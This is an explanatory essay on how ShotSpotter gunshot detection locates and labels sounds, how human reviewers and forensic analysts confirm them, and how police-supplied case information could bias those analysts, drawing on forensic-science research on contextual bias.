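# Contextual bias in human review of machine-flagged gunshot sounds

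## How a loud sound becomes a gunshot report

Acoustic gunshot detection systems use networks of outdoor microphones to pick up loud, sudden noises, then calculate where the noises came from and alert the police to those that seem to be gunfire. The best known is ShotSpotter. Its maker, SoundThinking, which was also called ShotSpotter until 2023, installed its first sensors in Redwood City, California, in 1996. In a letter to New York City's comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) said that more than 170 municipalities in the United States and abroad used the system.

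Software sorts the sounds first, and then people listen to them. In real-time review, a company employee confirms or overrules the algorithm in under a minute, before the police get an alert. In forensic review, an analyst re-examines the recordings, perhaps days or months later, and writes a report for court, usually because police or prosecutors want one. Either review can lead to a reclassification, which changes a sound's label, for example from firecracker to gunshot. Forensic review can also lead to a relocation, which changes the sound's estimated origin.

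Examiners in older forensic fields, such as fingerprint analysis, are susceptible to contextual bias, in which information they do not need for the task, such as a suspect's confession, can change how they interpret the evidence. Whether gunshot reviewers run the same risk depends first on who listens, when they listen, and what they already know about the case.

### From the microphone to a point on the map

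Suppose someone fires a pistol on a street that ShotSpotter covers. The sensors sit on light poles and similar structures. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, gives the usual density as fifteen to twenty per square mile, on the testimony of a company witness. (Brendan Max heads the forensic science division of the Cook County Public Defender in Chicago, an office that has fought ShotSpotter evidence in court, and his article is an argument against the system as well as a description of it.)

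Each sensor holds the last 24 hours of sound and overwrites anything older. When a noise starts abruptly and dies away fast, the sensor sends its measurements and the exact time of arrival to the company's server. Gunshots have that profile, and so do firecrackers, backfiring cars, nail guns and hammers. According to *ShotSpotter* (2026), the New York police department's public policy on the system, at least three sensors must pick up the sound before it is processed further.

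The software locates the shot from differences in when the sound reaches each sensor, a method called multilateration. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, a little faster in warm air. Suppose the bang reaches sensor A first, sensor B half a second later, and sensor C one second after A. The gun must then have been 170 metres closer to A than to B, and 340 metres closer to A than to C. On a map, the points 170 metres closer to A than to B form a curve called a hyperbola. The times at A and C give another hyperbola, and the shot came from where the two cross. This method doesn't require knowing the time of firing, which the software can calculate from the location. If the crossing point is 200 metres from A, the sound took about 0.59 seconds to reach A, so the software subtracts that from the arrival time at A.

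Locating a shot takes at least three sensors, and a fourth helps because three curves sometimes cross at two points. Echoes from buildings are a bigger problem. If the sound that sensor C recorded had bounced off a wall and arrived a tenth of a second late, one of the distances in the calculation would be wrong by 34 metres, which could put the shot at a different house. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021), written by the company's engineers, describes how the software deals with this. Echoes differ from sensor to sensor, so the software searches for the largest set of arrival times that fit sound travelling in straight lines from a single source, and discards the rest. It tolerates a mismatch of up to 40 milliseconds, or about 14 metres of travel.

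A test with live gunfire in Pittsburgh used three firearms at nine firing positions. Calculations using six or more sensors placed 96% of shots within 15 metres. This is a good result, but Pittsburgh has an unusually dense set of sensors, and the calculations started from sound arrivals that the company's software had already selected. Choosing the right arrivals is much of the difficulty, including in forensic review, where a person helps choose them.

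The server also labels the sound, but much less is public about how it chooses the label. Max points out that nobody outside the company has examined the classifier's instructions or the recordings that trained it. In the first draft of their policy, the New York police wrote that ShotSpotter uses no artificial intelligence or machine learning. They removed that line from the final version after a public comment that neither term has a standard definition in the industry.

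### Less than a minute in the review centre

SoundThinking's *Detailed Forensic Report* (2023), a sample of the document the company prepares for courts, describes the next step. Once the server has located a sound and classified it as possible gunfire, it forwards the incident to the Incident Review Center, where a human operator accepts or dismisses it. Sounds with other labels can also reach a reviewer. In a Chicago murder case, the algorithm labelled a sound a firecracker, and a reviewer relabelled it a gunshot. The whole process, from detection to alert, usually takes under sixty seconds, so the reviewer has much less than a minute.

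The reviewer gets the time, the calculated location, a picture of the sound wave and a short recording. In New York the recording runs from one second before the noise to one second after. Max cites trial testimony from 2017 about an operator who listened to the audio, looked at images of the waveform and "made a judgment call" to change the label from possible gunshots to multiple gunshots. Until June 2022 reviewers could also see the algorithm's confidence level. They normally have no information from the scene because no officer has arrived yet.

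The fullest public account of how reviewers should listen is a 19-page operations document from 2021, written by David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of the review centres. The company argued in court for more than a year that the document was a trade secret. The Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* made its contents public. Under the document, reviewers should consider whether the noise has the cadence of gunfire, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" (presumably because the trace of a gunshot starts wide and tapers off), and whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind." Valdez adds that the audio is sometimes compelling enough to override every other characteristic.

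Two reviewers who disagreed about cadence or the shape of a trace could go back to the recording, but this would not help them compare how certain they were, because a person can become certain for reasons that have little to do with the recording. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics specialist at Montana State University who read the document for the Associated Press, said that some recordings are obvious and others are just a "ping, ping, ping", where "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot."

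The New York police had asked the company to stop sending alerts for "probable gunfire" and to classify each sound as either gunfire or non-gunfire. In a section of the document titled "Adopting a New York State of Mind", Valdez presents this as good discipline, since it "trains the reviewer to be decisive and accurate". But reviewers must still put doubtful sounds in one category or the other, and their choice depends on their decision threshold, meaning how much a sound must resemble gunfire before they call it gunfire. Taken literally, the 100% criterion requires them to classify every doubtful sound as non-gunfire. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press instead expected haste and the demand for a definite answer to bias reviewers towards gunfire.

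The experts' worry has some basis. A victim or a 911 call can reveal a missed shooting, but a false alert may go unnoticed because officers usually find an empty street, as they often do after real gunfire. Reviewers who want to avoid trouble therefore have a reason to lean towards gunfire. Without test results, nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold moved, or in which direction. The New York preference also did not become universal. Under the Milwaukee Police Department's *ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* (2025), reviewers still classify sounds as a single gunshot, multiple gunshots or possible gunshots, and dismiss the rest.

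The document may also be an incomplete guide. The Cook County public defenders say it was the only paperwork they got after several subpoenas for manuals and scientific protocols. The company acknowledges having other training and operational materials, which it considers trade secrets.

The company added its own reviewers in 2011. Before that, 911 dispatchers and police judged each sound. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about the system, said in a 2013 hearing that the software sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen." He said the company liked to hire former soldiers and police officers, who know firearms, and musicians, who tend to have a better ear. Training included hundreds of recordings of gunfire and trips to rifle ranges.

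Max's account is less flattering. In job advertisements archived in 2021 and 2023, the company sought "excellent customer service skills" and a year of professional experience, preferably in a call centre. Training was two to six weeks of mentoring on the job, according to trial testimony from 2017. Max contrasts this with the one to two years of training for fingerprint examiners. The comparison is a little unfair to the company, since a fingerprint examiner's conclusion is meant for court, while a real-time reviewer's goes to a dispatcher, at least at first. The company maintains that it rigorously trains and tests everyone who reviews incidents in real time.

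A more recent SoundThinking advertisement for a senior manager of the review centre, online in March 2025, suggests a more formal operation. It mentions a "ShotSpotter Academy" for new staff, performance metrics with immediate corrective action, and a "service-first culture" towards customers. It lists experience in law enforcement or emergency response as a plus. The manager must also handle urgent escalations, including mass shootings and "officer involved" incidents, so staff at the review centre evidently sometimes learn what kind of event they are dealing with, although this is far less than knowing whom the police suspect.

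### What the police learn, and what they send back

If the reviewer confirms gunfire, the alert goes out. In New York it appears on a screen at police headquarters, where staff notify the communications section, and a dispatcher then assigns a patrol unit. Officers typically see a map with a dot inside a circle with a 25-metre radius, sometimes with the number of shots and a note that the shooter was moving.

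The police then form their own view of what happened, based partly on the alert. Under the Cleveland Division of Police's *Gunshot Detection System* (2025), officers who investigate at the scene should look at the alert and listen to the audio "for situational context" before they interview victims, witnesses or suspects. If a detective later tells the company where and when the shots were fired, that belief may have come partly from the company itself.

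Information flows the other way when officers think the system got something wrong. Cleveland officers must report false positives, gunfire that the system dismissed, gunfire that it never detected, and incidents that it put in the wrong place. For gunfire that produced no alert they give the suspected time and location, and the company checks the sensors nearby. The Baltimore Police Department's *ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection Service* (2024), a draft policy, asks for more. Within 24 hours of a miss, officers are to send the company the following:

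- the date, time and exact location, including whether the gun went off indoors or outdoors
- the calibre and the number of rounds or casings
- any other relevant evidence they have found

The New York arrangement is similar. Company staff may search a sensor's stored audio if someone gives them evidence that the system missed a gunshot.

Unlike in real-time review, the listener in this search already knows where and when police believe a gun was fired, and is looking for the sound. Listeners need a time and place to search a day of street noise, but it is less clear that they need the calibre or the casing count. South Side Weekly found that Chicago police emailed the company 575 times between January 1 and December 18, 2023 about gunfire they said the sensors had missed.

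There seems to be no public form specifically for asking the company to reclassify a sound or change its location. The closest is the "Shotspotter Notification" report, which records occasions when police ask the company for help. The journalist Todd Feathers attached two examples from Chicago to his public records request, *Pittsburgh Shotspotter Notification reports*, and suggested that these are reports police file when the system misses a shooting or misclassifies an incident. Pittsburgh had no such records to give him.

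Requests for a forensic report are better documented. A Baltimore detective who wants a report emails the head of the department's data division, giving the incident's identification number, location, date and time, the type of investigation and the police case number. SoundThinking's web form, the *Detailed Forensic Report Request Form*, has sections for the requestor, the shooting incident and the investigative services wanted. Under the Detroit Police Department's *Gunshot Detection System* (2023), the crime intelligence unit makes the request.

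Only the type of investigation and the case number on the Baltimore list go beyond the sound itself. An analyst who received only the listed items would know that the case was, say, a homicide, but not what the detectives thought had happened. However, the list only sets a minimum, and no public policy seems to stop a detective from sharing more by email or telephone. What detectives and analysts actually tell each other becomes public mainly through court testimony.

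### Back to the recording

Real-time review normally happens before the police have a theory of the case, so the reviewer can't absorb one from them. Forensic review often starts when they have a victim, a suspect and a version of events, and someone has asked for the report because of how it might bear on that version. But police sometimes want a forensic report early, to support a search warrant. After a shooting by an officer, the company can deliver one within 24 to 48 hours, according to SoundThinking's *Using ShotSpotter for Officer-Involved Shooting Cases*, though the officer may well have given an account by then.

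Detectives who want a quicker product can get an Investigative Lead Summary, which the software generates on demand without an analyst. It gives the time, sequence, number of rounds and location. An expert prepares the Detailed Forensic Report, which usually takes two to three weeks, according to SoundThinking's sales sheet *The Value of ShotSpotter Doesn't End at the Crime Scene* (2025). The sheet advertises the report as a way to establish who fired first, test a claim of self-defence or prove premeditation. It is hard to see how an analyst could address those questions without hearing some account of the disputed events.

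The company's sample gives a fair idea of the work. The analyst re-examines the incident by hand, with software that duplicates the real-time location algorithms, and may run it on selected parts of the data in order to separate noises from different sources. In the sample, five sensors took part in the automatic detection and the analyst used audio from four. The result is a table of nine shots in 3.3 seconds, each with its own coordinates and a time to the thousandth of a second. (The clocks may be that good. But Calhoun and colleagues accept arrivals up to 40 milliseconds away from the predicted time, so the moment of firing is probably less exact than its last digit. The gaps between shots from one spot should be more reliable, because each sound takes much the same path.)

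Analysts normally have to select data, for example to keep the sound of a passing truck out of the calculation. Their expectations could influence that selection, and a different choice of sensors or pulses can change the location or the number of shots. Every page of the sample has spaces at the top for the court docket number and the case name, and the company has filled in the case name as "US v John Doe". The analyst would therefore ordinarily know by the time of signing that there is a defendant.

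ShotSpotter denies that any of this distorts its findings. In July 2021 the news outlet VICE reported that the company had altered evidence to suit the police in prosecutions in Chicago and Rochester, New York. ShotSpotter (2021) replied that critics had confused two separate processes. It said that alerts take less than sixty seconds and are meant to get officers to the scene, while forensic reports take an expert eight hours on average and use different, specialised tools. The company said further analysis may find more rounds or correct the time or place, but that it had never altered a court report to fit "a police narrative". It called the reports "100% exact" on the number, timing, sequence and location of shots.

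Eight hours with the recordings should catch errors that a reviewer makes in half a minute, and a changed result is not evidence of bad faith. But the forensic analysis is less separate from the real-time system than the company suggests, because the company later said that its forensic software repeats the real-time location algorithms on data from the same sensors. The claim of exactness is also hard to reconcile with the sample report, which ends by warning that acoustic analysis is "complex and not comprehensive" and that readers should corroborate its conclusions with shell casings and witness statements. That advice is sensible if the analyst did not already know about the casings and statements. In its reply, the company denied that it alters evidence but did not address what its analysts know about a case when they start.

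Some police departments also review the audio themselves. Milwaukee has an Audio Review Center, where officers and detectives carry out their own forensic reviews of homicides and other shootings. The department also trains some of its members to testify about ShotSpotter evidence and orders a Detailed Forensic Report from the company for every homicide. Police reviewers are closer to an investigation than the company's reviewers are.

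Gunshot reports can end up as evidence in court. Baltimore's draft policy requires a Detailed Forensic Report before the company can give expert testimony, and the sample report ends with a declaration that its author could and would testify to its contents. The company counted 190 court cases with its evidence and testimony in 2021, and by August 2025 its experts had testified in more than 400. By July 2024 it had also prepared 586 forensic reports for New York proceedings at the request of the city's police or prosecutors. Attorneys can request testimony through SoundThinking's *Expert Witness Services Request Form* and pay $350 an hour for it, with a five-hour minimum. Police pay nothing for a report that supports a search warrant or concerns a shooting by an officer.

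The basic process has stayed the same into 2026. Under the New York policy of February 2026, sensors still detect a sound and a human analyst reviews it before an alert goes out. SoundThinking's *How ShotSpotter Forensic Services Supports Your Agency in High-Profile Shooting Investigations*, online in August 2026, still distinguishes an automated summary from an expert's report. In *ShotSpotter Forensics in High-Profile Gun Investigations*, from the same month, the company offers the report as an aid to "the corroboration or discrediting of other evidence". The head of its forensic and litigation work, Melissa Dooher, spent 25 years as a prosecutor in Oakland, according to SoundThinking's *Beyond the Gunshot*. The company does not appear to have announced any move to withhold the police account of a case from its analysts.

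## What contextual bias is, and which information an analyst needs

Police have to tell an analyst some things, such as which shooting the report is about and roughly when it happened. It is hard to separate the information an analyst needs from information that could only distort the analysis, and doing so requires a more precise idea of bias than the everyday one.

In *The forensic confirmation bias*, Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) use that term for the ways a person's existing beliefs, expectations, motives and situation can influence how they collect, perceive and interpret evidence in a criminal case. Gunshot analysts collect evidence when they choose which sensors' audio to open, perceive it when they hear a faint pulse as a shot, and interpret it when they decide that the shooter was moving.

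Contextual bias is narrower. Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, define it as the effect of task-irrelevant information on examiners' decisions. Finding it therefore means comparing an analyst's judgment with the one the same analyst would have made without the information. A correct judgment can still be biased. If a detective rightly says that someone fired twice, and the analyst hears the second shot only because of that, the analyst was biased even though the count is right. An analyst who distrusts a detective may instead be biased against the detective's account.

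Examiners can be biased without being dishonest. Kassin and colleagues explain that people can reach the conclusion they expected without noticing that the expectation influenced them. Some examiners take the suggestion that they are biased as an insult. A chair of the Fingerprint Society wrote in 2007 that an examiner swayed by stories and gory images was either incapable of the work or so immature that he or she should "seek employment at Disneyland". The law professor Wang Jinxi argues in *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Science* that it is a mistake to treat bias as an ethical lapse, because doing so leads to ethics training, which doesn't help, and stigmatises examiners who have done nothing unethical.

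Experience doesn't remove contextual bias, and Wang gives a reason why it might make it worse. Experts are fast because they recognise patterns, using what they already know to decide what to attend to and what to ignore, instead of building each judgment from raw detail. This is how someone who has heard thousands of gunshots can pick one out of traffic noise. But a phone call from a detective can also create expectations, and these can guide an analyst's attention just as those from years of listening do.

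In 2004 several FBI fingerprint examiners matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon. An examiner working for Mayfield's defence, who had no obvious motive to help the FBI, agreed with them. The Spanish authorities then matched the print to someone else, and the US government apologised and paid Mayfield two million dollars. The official inquiry listed confirmation bias as one contributing factor, though we can't tell from one case how large a factor it was.

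Contextual bias can affect an analyst's judgment only when the evidence leaves room for doubt. A detective's theory is unlikely to make an analyst hear an unmistakable burst of gunfire as a firecracker. The danger is in ambiguous recordings, like the "ping, ping, ping" that Robert Maher described to the Associated Press.

### Other reasons a label might change

Suppose a city had a complete log of its ShotSpotter labels that recorded the algorithm's label for each sound, every later change, who made it, and what police had told that person before the change. How would contextual bias show up in it?

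An analyst can agree with the police without being biased by their account. If police gave their opinion on 100 ambiguous sounds and were right about 90, a perfect analyst who had never spoken to them would agree with them 90 times. A biased analyst would also sometimes agree with them on the ten they got wrong, and that is the evidence of bias. Since the true source of a sound is rarely known in casework, a more practical sign would be that analysts who had heard the police account agreed with it more often than analysts who had not, on comparable recordings. The difference should be largest for ambiguous sounds.

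Deliberate falsification differs from contextual bias because the person changing the label knows that the recording doesn't support it. A falsifier doesn't need ambiguity, so the log might contain changes to clear recordings, or changes made without opening the audio. Messages might also contradict the report. But a careful falsifier who relabeled only ambiguous sounds would leave much the same pattern as an honest, biased analyst. ShotSpotter says that, when police report a missed shooting, an audit trail records who opened a sensor's stored audio and who requested the search. That would help to catch a falsifier, but to detect contextual bias, an auditor would also need to know what the requester said. The company's denial in 2021 that it alters evidence for the police was about falsification, so it could be true even if the company's analysts were biased.

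Pressure to please a customer could affect a reviewer who knows nothing about a shooting except which police department is paying. Kassin and colleagues include motives in their broad definition, so this pressure overlaps with contextual bias, but the two should produce different patterns in the log. Customer pressure would shift the labels for one department from a certain date, perhaps after a complaint or before a contract renewal, without affecting other cities. The shift would not depend on what police believed about each sound. The Associated Press reported that New York police asked to drop "probable gunfire". That request would produce a sudden shift of this kind, even if the department only wanted clearer alerts.

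Random error is fairly common in forensic examination. According to Kassin and colleagues, fingerprint examiners who saw the same evidence twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. In a Dutch study, six firearms examiners judged six pairs of bullets twice, several months apart, and 10 of the 36 judgments changed, although the accompanying case story had no significant effect. Random changes should go in both directions and be unrelated to what police believe.

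But police can make random changes look like bias by choosing which results to question. Kassin and colleagues mention that police and prosecutors sometimes ask for a re-examination when a result is unhelpful. Suppose analysts have labelled 100 doubtful sounds as gunfire and another 100 as something else, and that a second listen would reverse 28% of each group, roughly the Dutch rate. Police ask for a second listen only to the sounds labelled as something else. The log then contains 28 changes, all to gunfire and so all in the police's favour, even though no analyst was biased. So anyone studying such a log should count every request for a second listen, including those that changed nothing.

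Automation bias mostly leads reviewers to keep the algorithm's label, so a list of the labels they changed would miss it. An auditor would have to look for labels that reviewers confirmed and later evidence contradicted. The best public description of what reviewers used to see is the Policing Project's *Privacy Audit & Assessment of ShotSpotter, Inc.'s Gunshot Detection Technology* (2020). The Policing Project, a non-profit at New York University's law school, watched reviewers at work in 2019 but did not examine accuracy. ShotSpotter paid for the audit, and ShotSpotter's chief executive sat on the Project's advisory board. Reviewers saw the algorithm's best guess, such as "gunshot" or "helicopter", and its confidence level, which was removed in June 2022. An analyst could compare reviews from before and after the removal. If reviewers had been relying on the confidence level, they should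 have become more willing to overrule the algorithm's most confident labels once it was gone.

A reviewer can reasonably take background frequencies into account, though doing so can look like bias. Suppose a recording has features that are three times as probable if the sound was a gunshot as if it was a firework, which is a likelihood ratio of three. On a night when gunshots and fireworks are equally common, the odds are three to one for a gunshot, a probability of 75%. On the Fourth of July there might be nine fireworks for every gunshot, which would make the odds three to nine, a probability of 25%. A sensible reviewer could therefore label the same recording differently on the two nights.

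The Policing Project lists time of day and location among the factors reviewers consider. If reviewers use these well, the labels in the log should vary by date and neighbourhood according to how common gunfire actually is, whether or not police have commented on a particular sound. Much depends on where reviewers get their estimates of how common it is. If they learn that a neighbourhood is violent from earlier alerts that nobody verified, they may hear gunfire there partly because reviewers labelled earlier sounds there as gunfire.

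### Testing what an analyst needs

The usual test of relevance comes from *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a 2015 statement by the National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body. Information is task-relevant if a competent analyst needs it to draw conclusions about the question at hand, from the physical evidence submitted for examination, by correctly applying an accepted method. All of these conditions must hold. A confession may be excellent evidence that the suspect fired a gun, but it is not task-relevant to locating the origin of a sound by multilateration, because the method does not use it.

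One commenter on the draft wanted the rule to cover only fields that trace evidence to a single source, such as a particular finger, and not fields that sort evidence into classes. The Commission's subcommittee refused because context can bias classification too, and cited a study of anthropologists assessing skeletons. Deciding whether a bang was a gunshot or a firework is classification, so the subcommittee's reasoning is relevant to gunshot review.

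"Needs" is still a vague word. The legal scholar David Kaye (2015), in *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests*, favours a criterion from statistics called conditional independence, which makes it more precise. Let E be the recording, H the hypothesis that the sound was a gunshot fired at a certain spot, and I some further piece of information. The information is irrelevant if

P(E | H and I) = P(E | H),

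and if the same holds for the rival hypotheses. In words, once we assume what made the sound and where, the information does not change what we should expect to find in the recording. It then can't change the likelihood ratio.

Sensor positions are clearly relevant by this criterion, because without them the arrival times say nothing about where the gun was. They are also harmless, since they were the same before the shooting and don't depend on anybody's account of it. (Here the analyst needs something that the police should not have. The Policing Project advised the company not to give police precise sensor locations, for privacy reasons.)

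Weather is also relevant, mainly because temperature changes the speed of sound. SoundThinking's sample court report gives a speed of 343 metres per second, which is correct at about 20°C, but the speed at freezing point is about 331. Two of the sensors in the sample are 88 and 816 metres from the shooting, a difference of 728 metres. Sound travels that distance in 2.12 seconds at 20°C and 2.20 seconds at freezing point. An analyst who confused the two temperatures would misjudge the difference in distance by about 25 metres, as much as the radius of the circle that officers see on the map. Analysts can get the temperature from a weather station without asking a detective.

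An officer's statement that the suspect fired is irrelevant to the analyst's task. A gun sounds the same whoever fires it, so the statement can't help the analyst label a sound, locate it or count the shots. If the statement includes something useful, such as the time, someone else can pass on only that. SoundThinking says its forensic reports on shootings by officers help to assess "whether accounts align with the acoustic record". The analyst should therefore finish the timeline without seeing the accounts, and someone can then compare the two.

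The position of a suspect's car is also irrelevant, and it is more dangerous than the officer's statement because it gives the analyst a specific point on the map to aim for. The sound of a shot fired from a particular street corner reaches the sensors at the same times whether the suspect parked there or a mile away. The car could matter as a physical object if it muffled or reflected the sound. The analyst might then need to know that a vehicle was there, but not whose it was.

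Some people doubt that examiners should always do without irrelevant information. Curley and colleagues point out that a biased decision is not necessarily wrong, and that context may sometimes make decisions more accurate. For example, if detectives are usually correct about where a shooting happened, an analyst who defers to them will often be correct too. Kaye considers a similar objection, that statisticians often accept a little bias for greater precision. He answers that context would make the analyst more accurate about the wrong question. The court wants to know how strong the scientific evidence is, and will combine it with the other evidence itself. If the analyst's conclusion already mixes the two, a judge or jury can't tell how much weight the science deserves.

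He adds that mixing the two undermines tests of whether a method works. If polygraph examiners form an impression of the person as well as reading the charts, a study of their accuracy can't show how informative the charts are by themselves. A study of gunshot analysts who knew what police had found would have the same problem.

Kaye's answer is stronger for forensic review than for real-time review. A reviewer deciding whether to send a patrol car has good reason to use anything that makes the decision more accurate, including the date. A court report on the same sound should give the equivalent of the likelihood ratio of three and leave the jury to account for the date being the Fourth of July.

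### A time to search and a number to find

The time window is the hardest item to judge. An analyst can't sensibly search a day of stored audio for a missed shot without one, and the Commission's subcommittee accepted that information needed to decide which examinations to carry out is relevant, "at least at the initial stage". But people rarely request a search of four minutes in which nothing happened, so giving the analyst a window implies that there is a shot to find.

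The company's rules make the hint stronger. According to the Policing Project, police had to supply the date, time and location, along with some proof of the shooting, such as casings or eyewitness statements. A witness who had only heard a shot was not enough. In February 2026, the NYPD policy still required evidence of a shot the system had missed. These rules are meant to protect privacy by stopping police from asking the company to trawl through street recordings, but they also mean that the company must have some reason to believe a shot was fired before it searches. The Policing Project described a process in which employees who had the police information first checked pictures of the sound for sharp noises at the relevant time and place, then listened to the ones they found.

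A wider window would make the hint less specific, but it would also be more likely to contain an unrelated noise. Suppose a neighbourhood averages six sharp noises an hour, none of them gunfire, at random times. The chance that at least one falls in a two-minute window is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. In a one-hour window it is over 99%, and an analyst who searches the full hour may have to decide whether a noise is the one the police are looking for. So a narrow window is better if police are confident of the time.

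The searcher therefore needs the time window but not the reason for it. They could receive "9.10 to 9.14 p.m., near this junction" without hearing that a man was shot or that officers found casings. Someone else could check the proof. Labelling the sound is a separate task from finding it, so once the searcher has cut out a clip, a second person can judge whether it is gunfire without knowing why anyone wanted it.

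An analyst can legitimately use a witness's address to choose which sensors to open in the search, though the name of the neighbourhood is often enough. The address is irrelevant to calculating the origin, because what the witness said doesn't affect when the sound reached the sensors. It is also risky, because an analyst who has an address in mind can tell which choices of sensors and pulses give the "right" answer.

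Investigators should withhold the exact address the witness reported until the analyst has recorded either a location or two candidate locations. If data from only three sensors leave two possible locations, the address might settle which is correct. But the location would then rest partly on the witness's account, which should be disclosed in the report, and it couldn't later be used as independent support for that account.

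The number of cartridge cases found at the scene is irrelevant to counting shots from audio because, given the number of shots actually fired, it doesn't change what the recording should contain. It is easy to accept without scrutiny because it looks more like a scientific measurement than a witness's story does. It is still useful for checking a finding afterward. If the analyst counts eight shots and officers recover nine cases, perhaps the sensors missed a shot, or the analyst mistook one for an echo.

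Knowing how many casings officers found can also seriously bias an analyst's count of the shots. In SoundThinking's sample report, the shortest gap between shots is 0.227 seconds, and a wall about 40 metres behind a sensor would send back an echo after a similar delay. An analyst might hear eight clear pulses and a ninth, fainter one. Knowing that officers found nine casings would give the analyst a reason to call the faint pulse a shot, while knowing that they found eight would give a reason to call it an echo. Either report would match the casings, but the match would be weak evidence that the count was right, because the casings had influenced it. The number of casings may also differ from the number of shots, since revolvers don't eject them, shooters sometimes pick them up, and some may be left over from an earlier shooting.

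The analyst should therefore see the count only after writing down a number, and any later change should carry its own date and reason. Withholding the count until then might take some effort, because officers can log casings and victims in SoundThinking's own app, through its Ground Truth feature. The company describes how police supervisors and detectives see these entries, but does not say whether its forensic analysts can see them too.

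The company also asks police for information that is hard to classify. Its checklist for shootings by officers includes whether any shots "may have been indoors, inside vehicles, or near reflecting surfaces", to help analysts explain odd features of the sound. This is relevant by the statistical criterion, because a shot inside a car produces a different recording from one in the open. But it may also reveal most of the police theory. Kaye asks what should happen when relevant information adds little to the analysis but carries a serious risk of bias. He notes that the Commission took no position, and suggests that the situation may never arise. This checklist item is plausibly an example of it. Analysts can find the reflecting surfaces on a map, and they could ask about vehicles only after recording that the sound had a feature they couldn't otherwise explain.

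Unlike the other items, the algorithm's label comes from the recording itself, so it can't reflect the police theory if the algorithm wasn't given that theory. Kassin and colleagues nevertheless count computer-generated lists of suspects among the contextual influences on examiners. For a forensic analyst who has hours to listen, the label is irrelevant to deciding what the sound was. The analyst may need an incident number to find the file, but the number can be provided without the label.

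Whether a reviewer should see the algorithm's label during real-time review depends on the purpose of the review. A reviewer who needs to make the best possible decision within a minute can reasonably consider the label, especially if the algorithm picks up features that people miss. But if the review is meant to be an independent check, the reviewer should listen before seeing it. SoundThinking's *Overview of Community Privacy Protections* (2026) describes reviewers as listening to "double check that it is actually gunfire", which suggests a check that starts from the algorithm's answer. The Policing Project found that the software often discarded sounds it classified as helicopters or fireworks before any reviewer heard them, so even with the label hidden, a reviewer could infer something about the algorithm's classification from the fact that a sound had arrived.

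### Who decides what is relevant

The Commission left each discipline to define relevance for itself, which makes sense because outsiders may not know that a gunshot analyst needs the temperature. But this approach relies on broad agreement within each discipline, which may not exist. In *What do Forensic Analysts Consider Relevant to their Decision Making?*, Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) asked 183 analysts in biology, chemistry, pattern evidence and crime scene investigation about 16 kinds of information on cases, suspects and victims. The analysts could call each kind essential, irrelevant, or something they would review if available. Of the 64 combinations of discipline and information, the analysts were unanimous on three and directly contradicted each other on 45.

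The analysts disagreed less than this suggests. More than three-quarters of them agreed on 36 of the 64, so at least 17 of the contradictions involved a clear majority and some dissenters. Most analysts outside crime scene investigation also agreed that they didn't need personal information about suspects or victims. Crime scene investigators disagreed among themselves the most, which is understandable because their job is to gather information. A gunshot analyst who searches stored audio for a missed shot is doing something similar, and might want to know more than an analyst who only labels a clip.

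The survey did not cover gunshot acoustics, and leaving the decision to that discipline would largely mean leaving it to SoundThinking, which holds the recordings, employs the analysts and sells the service to the police. Its engineers know best what the calculations require, but they are less well placed to decide what the police should not be allowed to tell the analysts. An outside standards body could ask the engineers to show, for each item of information, how changing it changes the calculation. They could easily do this for temperature, but it is hard to see how they could do it for a suspect's criminal record.

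Detectives are poor judges of relevance for the opposite reason, since they know the case but not the method. When a commenter asked whether an analyst could talk to a detective about which samples to test first, the Commission's subcommittee replied that a case manager should handle this, or that the laboratory should shield the analyst in some other way. Crime laboratory directors asked whether case managers were realistic in small laboratories, and whether the rule should also apply to technical reviewers, who check a colleague's work. The subcommittee answered that case managers were only one option, and that technical reviewers did not need irrelevant information either. Another commenter worried about electronic file systems that show everything to everyone, and the subcommittee replied that laboratories can and should change them.

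The analyst on the case, however honest or skilled, is the worst person to decide which information they should see, because they would have to read it to judge whether it is relevant. Analysts may also misjudge how the information affects them. Curley and colleagues cite a survey in which forensic examiners were most likely to see bias in other fields, less likely in their own, and least likely in themselves.

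## What experiments on forensic examiners have found

Examiners can't reliably tell whether case information has influenced them, so researchers have to change the information and see whether the conclusions change too. One way is to give an examiner the same evidence twice, with different case information the second time. This works even without ground truth (certain knowledge of who left a print or what made a sound), because an examiner who calls a pair of prints a match and later a non-match can't have been right both times.

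### Fingerprint experts and their own old cases

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the next twelve months. For each expert, the researchers found an archived pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed all five matches. A colleague then gave each participant their old pair and described it as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. The participants had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and the researchers told them to ignore the background information and judge only the prints.

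Three of the five examiners now called the prints a definite non-match. A fourth found too little information to decide, and one still called them a match.

Curley and colleagues object that the study had no control group of experts who re-examined an old pair without being told a story about it. Examiners sometimes change their minds for no apparent reason, so the criticism is fair, but such changes probably don't explain the result. In the Dutch bullet study, about 28% of repeated judgments changed. If each fingerprint expert had a 28% chance of changing without any influence, the chance of at least four of the five doing so would be about 2%.

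The story the experts were told is a bigger problem. They heard what seemed to be the right answer, from a famous case in which their own profession had been publicly wrong, rather than a detective's doubts or a suspect's alibi. Few detectives could speak about a sound with as much authority as that case carried.

Dror and colleagues admit that the context was strong, but argue that the result would be striking even in a much larger sample. They say that if they had tested 50 experts and all the additional ones had resisted, roughly 10% would still have been susceptible. The exact figure is four in 50, or 8%, which is about how often experts changed their judgments when given no contextual story in another experiment by two of the same researchers.

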